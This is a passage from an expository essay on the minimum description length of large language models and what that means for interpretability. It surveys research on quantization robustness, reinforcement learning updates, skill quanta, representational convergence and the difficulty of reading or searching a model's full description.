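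Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the earlier studies mistook an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the data. The learning rate sets the size of the training steps, and developers usually reduce it towards the end of training. The team rounded the weights in hundreds of snapshots of openly documented models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In one model, SmolLM3, the damage from rounding grew quickly at the start, stayed fairly level for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

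They also trained a 160-million-parameter model and reduced the learning rate after different amounts of data, up to 100 billion tokens. Rounding did about the same damage each time. When they repeated Kumar's experiment with a different learning rate schedule, the damage grew more slowly with data in one model and did not grow at all in another. Averaging several snapshots of a model also reduced the damage from rounding.

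Rounding a model's weights does more damage when the loss rises steeply around them, and the training schedule can change that steepness without much change in what the model has learned. This makes rounding damage weaker evidence of how much information the weights hold. However, the loss on new text also drops when the learning rate falls, so the model may be learning details at that stage that require more precise weights.

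Who is right makes little difference to explainability. If large models tolerate 4 bits per parameter but no less, describing a trillion-parameter model this way takes 500 gigabytes instead of 75, and no person could read either description.

### What reinforcement learning adds

After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Current models get much of their skill at mathematics and programming from this stage, but it may add little to the length of their description.

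In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model by adjusting only a handful of numbers, which fixed random matrices spread over the model's layers. Adjusting 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 76% to 91%. Elsewhere the paper gives the starting accuracy as 88.2%, which would reduce the gain to about 3 percentage points. The results on a wider set of six mathematics tests are more convincing. The average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% from adjusting all 7.6 billion parameters.

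Supervised training on written answers did much worse with so few trainable parameters. Morris and colleagues explain that a written answer contains many details irrelevant to solving the problem, and the model has to learn them all. A reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded. Their run used 7,500 word problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits.

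Larger models needed even fewer numbers, probably because they already had most of the skills. Like the 200 numbers used to fine-tune RoBERTa, the 13 describe only what this stage of training adds. Longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks could add far more than 26 bytes, since the limit set by the rewards grows with the number of attempts.

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how much each stage of training changes a model's output compared with a random weight change of the same size. Long stretches of ordinary training moved the weights by over a third of their norm but affected prose no more than random changes would. Reinforcement learning moved the weights by about a thousandth of their norm and had roughly 400 to 1,500 times the effect of a random change of the same size. Such a small, targeted change could be easier to explain than the rest of the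 model, though researchers would still have to work out what it does.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such changes are also sparse, with most weights staying the same. Some of this sparsity may be an artefact of numerical precision. Shiromani found that training a small model directly in a common 16-bit format leaves between 36% and 99% of its weights unchanged, because the format rounds small updates away.

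### Rounding models that reason at length

Long written reasoning makes it harder for a compressed model to match the original. If rounding changes one token in 1,000, the chance that a 10,000-token response is identical is about 1 in 22,000. The final answer may still be the same, but *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that small errors can build up until it changes.

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits mostly preserves its answers. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found no loss of accuracy with 4-bit weights, but a serious risk of losing accuracy below 4 bits. It also found that the rounded models did not write more, though two later studies found that they sometimes do. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that models at 3 or 4 bits often kept their accuracy but used more steps and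 repeated themselves more. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), the length of the reasoning hardly changed with 4-bit weights, but one 3-bit method made it 32% longer. Larger models were less affected, and one 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4% of its accuracy on average at 3 bits.

So a 4-bit file may describe a model's answers well without describing how the model reaches them in writing.

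### A long tail of small skills

Even a very long description might consist of parts that are easy to explain one at a time. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that language models work this way. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in separate units called quanta, each a fact or skill that the model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently used quanta first.

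They also assume that the *k*th most common quantum is useful on a share of examples proportional to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. After a model has learned the *n* most common quanta, the remaining loss comes from the rarer ones, whose shares add up to a total proportional to *n*<sup>−α</sup>. This would explain why the loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, even if they learn each skill suddenly.

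For Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured the exponent α at about 0.083. At that value, halving the remaining loss takes about 4,000 times as many quanta. A larger model would then mostly add a huge number of rarely useful quanta.

The idea works on artificial data. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity tasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each task abruptly, mostly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Language models fit the idea less neatly. The loss on some tokens drops at one particular model size, but on most tokens it falls at several sizes, so if the idea is right, each of those predictions must depend on several quanta. Michaud and colleagues also sorted a model's predictions into groups that seemed to share a skill, such as continuing a numbered list, but they say their evidence on how often models use each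 skill is tentative.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training time, and offers an alternative in which learning one skill speeds up the next. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, also let skills build on one another. For example, a network that has learned to square a number can reach the eighth power by squaring three times. They expect a few widely used basic skills and a rapidly growing number of rarer ones that depend on them. They extracted candidate skills from training snapshots of a small transformer that writes numbers as English words, and assembled them into a readable model that preserved much of the transformer's behaviour, but nobody has done this for a large language model.

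The theory of quanta is hard to reconcile with the slow growth of information in larger models. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, as Michaud and colleagues assume, a model ten times larger has ten times as many quanta, but Finzi's formula gives it only about three times as much information. Both can be right if rare skills take fewer bits because they reuse common ones, as Minniti and colleagues suppose. But a fact such as a founding year has no common skills to reuse, so if the rare quanta are mostly facts, they would not take fewer bits in this way.

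### Whether large models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that deep networks are biased toward simple fits to the data, "and the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". Larger models would then have fewer possible solutions and develop similar internal representations, even if one trains on images and another on text. If so, much of what researchers learn by explaining one model might apply to the next.

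Their main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours in two models. For each photograph in a captioned set, one finds the ten other photographs that a vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to the photograph's caption. The two lists tend to overlap more as the models become more capable.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, question how far the agreement goes, noting that larger models can look more alike by chance. Some similarity measures rise with the number of values in each representation, even for unrelated models. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer models give 576 pairs and two 80-layer models give 6,400, so the deeper models are more likely to produce a close match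 by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the photographs and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data mostly stopped rising with model size, but the overlap between neighbours kept rising. They conclude that as models grow, their representations become more alike in which items are close together but not in how far apart the items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) replies that the measures differ both in scale and in what they compare, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

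Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers. In one family of models, it changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction. They consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

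*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they are similar mainly in how they process the input, and much less in how they reason about it. Untrained models scored 0.864 on its measure of similarity and trained models 0.612, so much of the similarity must come from the shared architecture.

None of these studies measured description length, and models could converge on something very complex. Two models that memorised the same encyclopedia would agree with each other, but neither would be simple. Marty's experiment also suggests that large models may instead agree because they are trained on enough data to justify the same complex features. The evidence for convergence is more useful for reusing explanations than for finding short ones.

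### Using a description too long to read

If the 75 gigabytes were English text at six bytes a word, they would be 12.5 billion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would take about 285 years. The real code is not text, and a readable version would probably be longer.

A reader could start with the most used parts. If the power law measured on Pythia holds for infinitely many quanta, the 10,000 most common account for about 56% of all uses and the most common million for about 70%. Reading these could teach someone a lot about how a model usually works, but it would be a poor way to find a rare and dangerous behaviour. Random sampling is no better. If 100 parts out of a billion are dangerous, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding any.

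Another model could summarise the description. Shortening 12.5 billion words a millionfold leaves 12,500, about the length of a long magazine article, and the reader could ask for more detail wherever something looks important. But a list of unrelated facts has no shorter form, so the summary has to leave out nearly all of them, and the reader depends on the summarising model to select the ones that matter. The model can also be wrong, and a person can check only a tiny part of its work.

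It is often more practical to ask one question about a model and look only at the parts that bear on it. Minniti and colleagues mention circuit tracing, which follows how the parts of a model interact on a single prompt and can help explain why it gave a particular answer. But the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for one token, so someone still has to choose what to look at.

Showing that a model will never do something requires considering every part of it. Software can do this without anyone reading the whole description. For example, it could list every neuron that responds to signs of a safety test and trace what each one affects. But someone has to know what to search for, and the search could miss a harmful behaviour that arises from many ordinary parts acting together.
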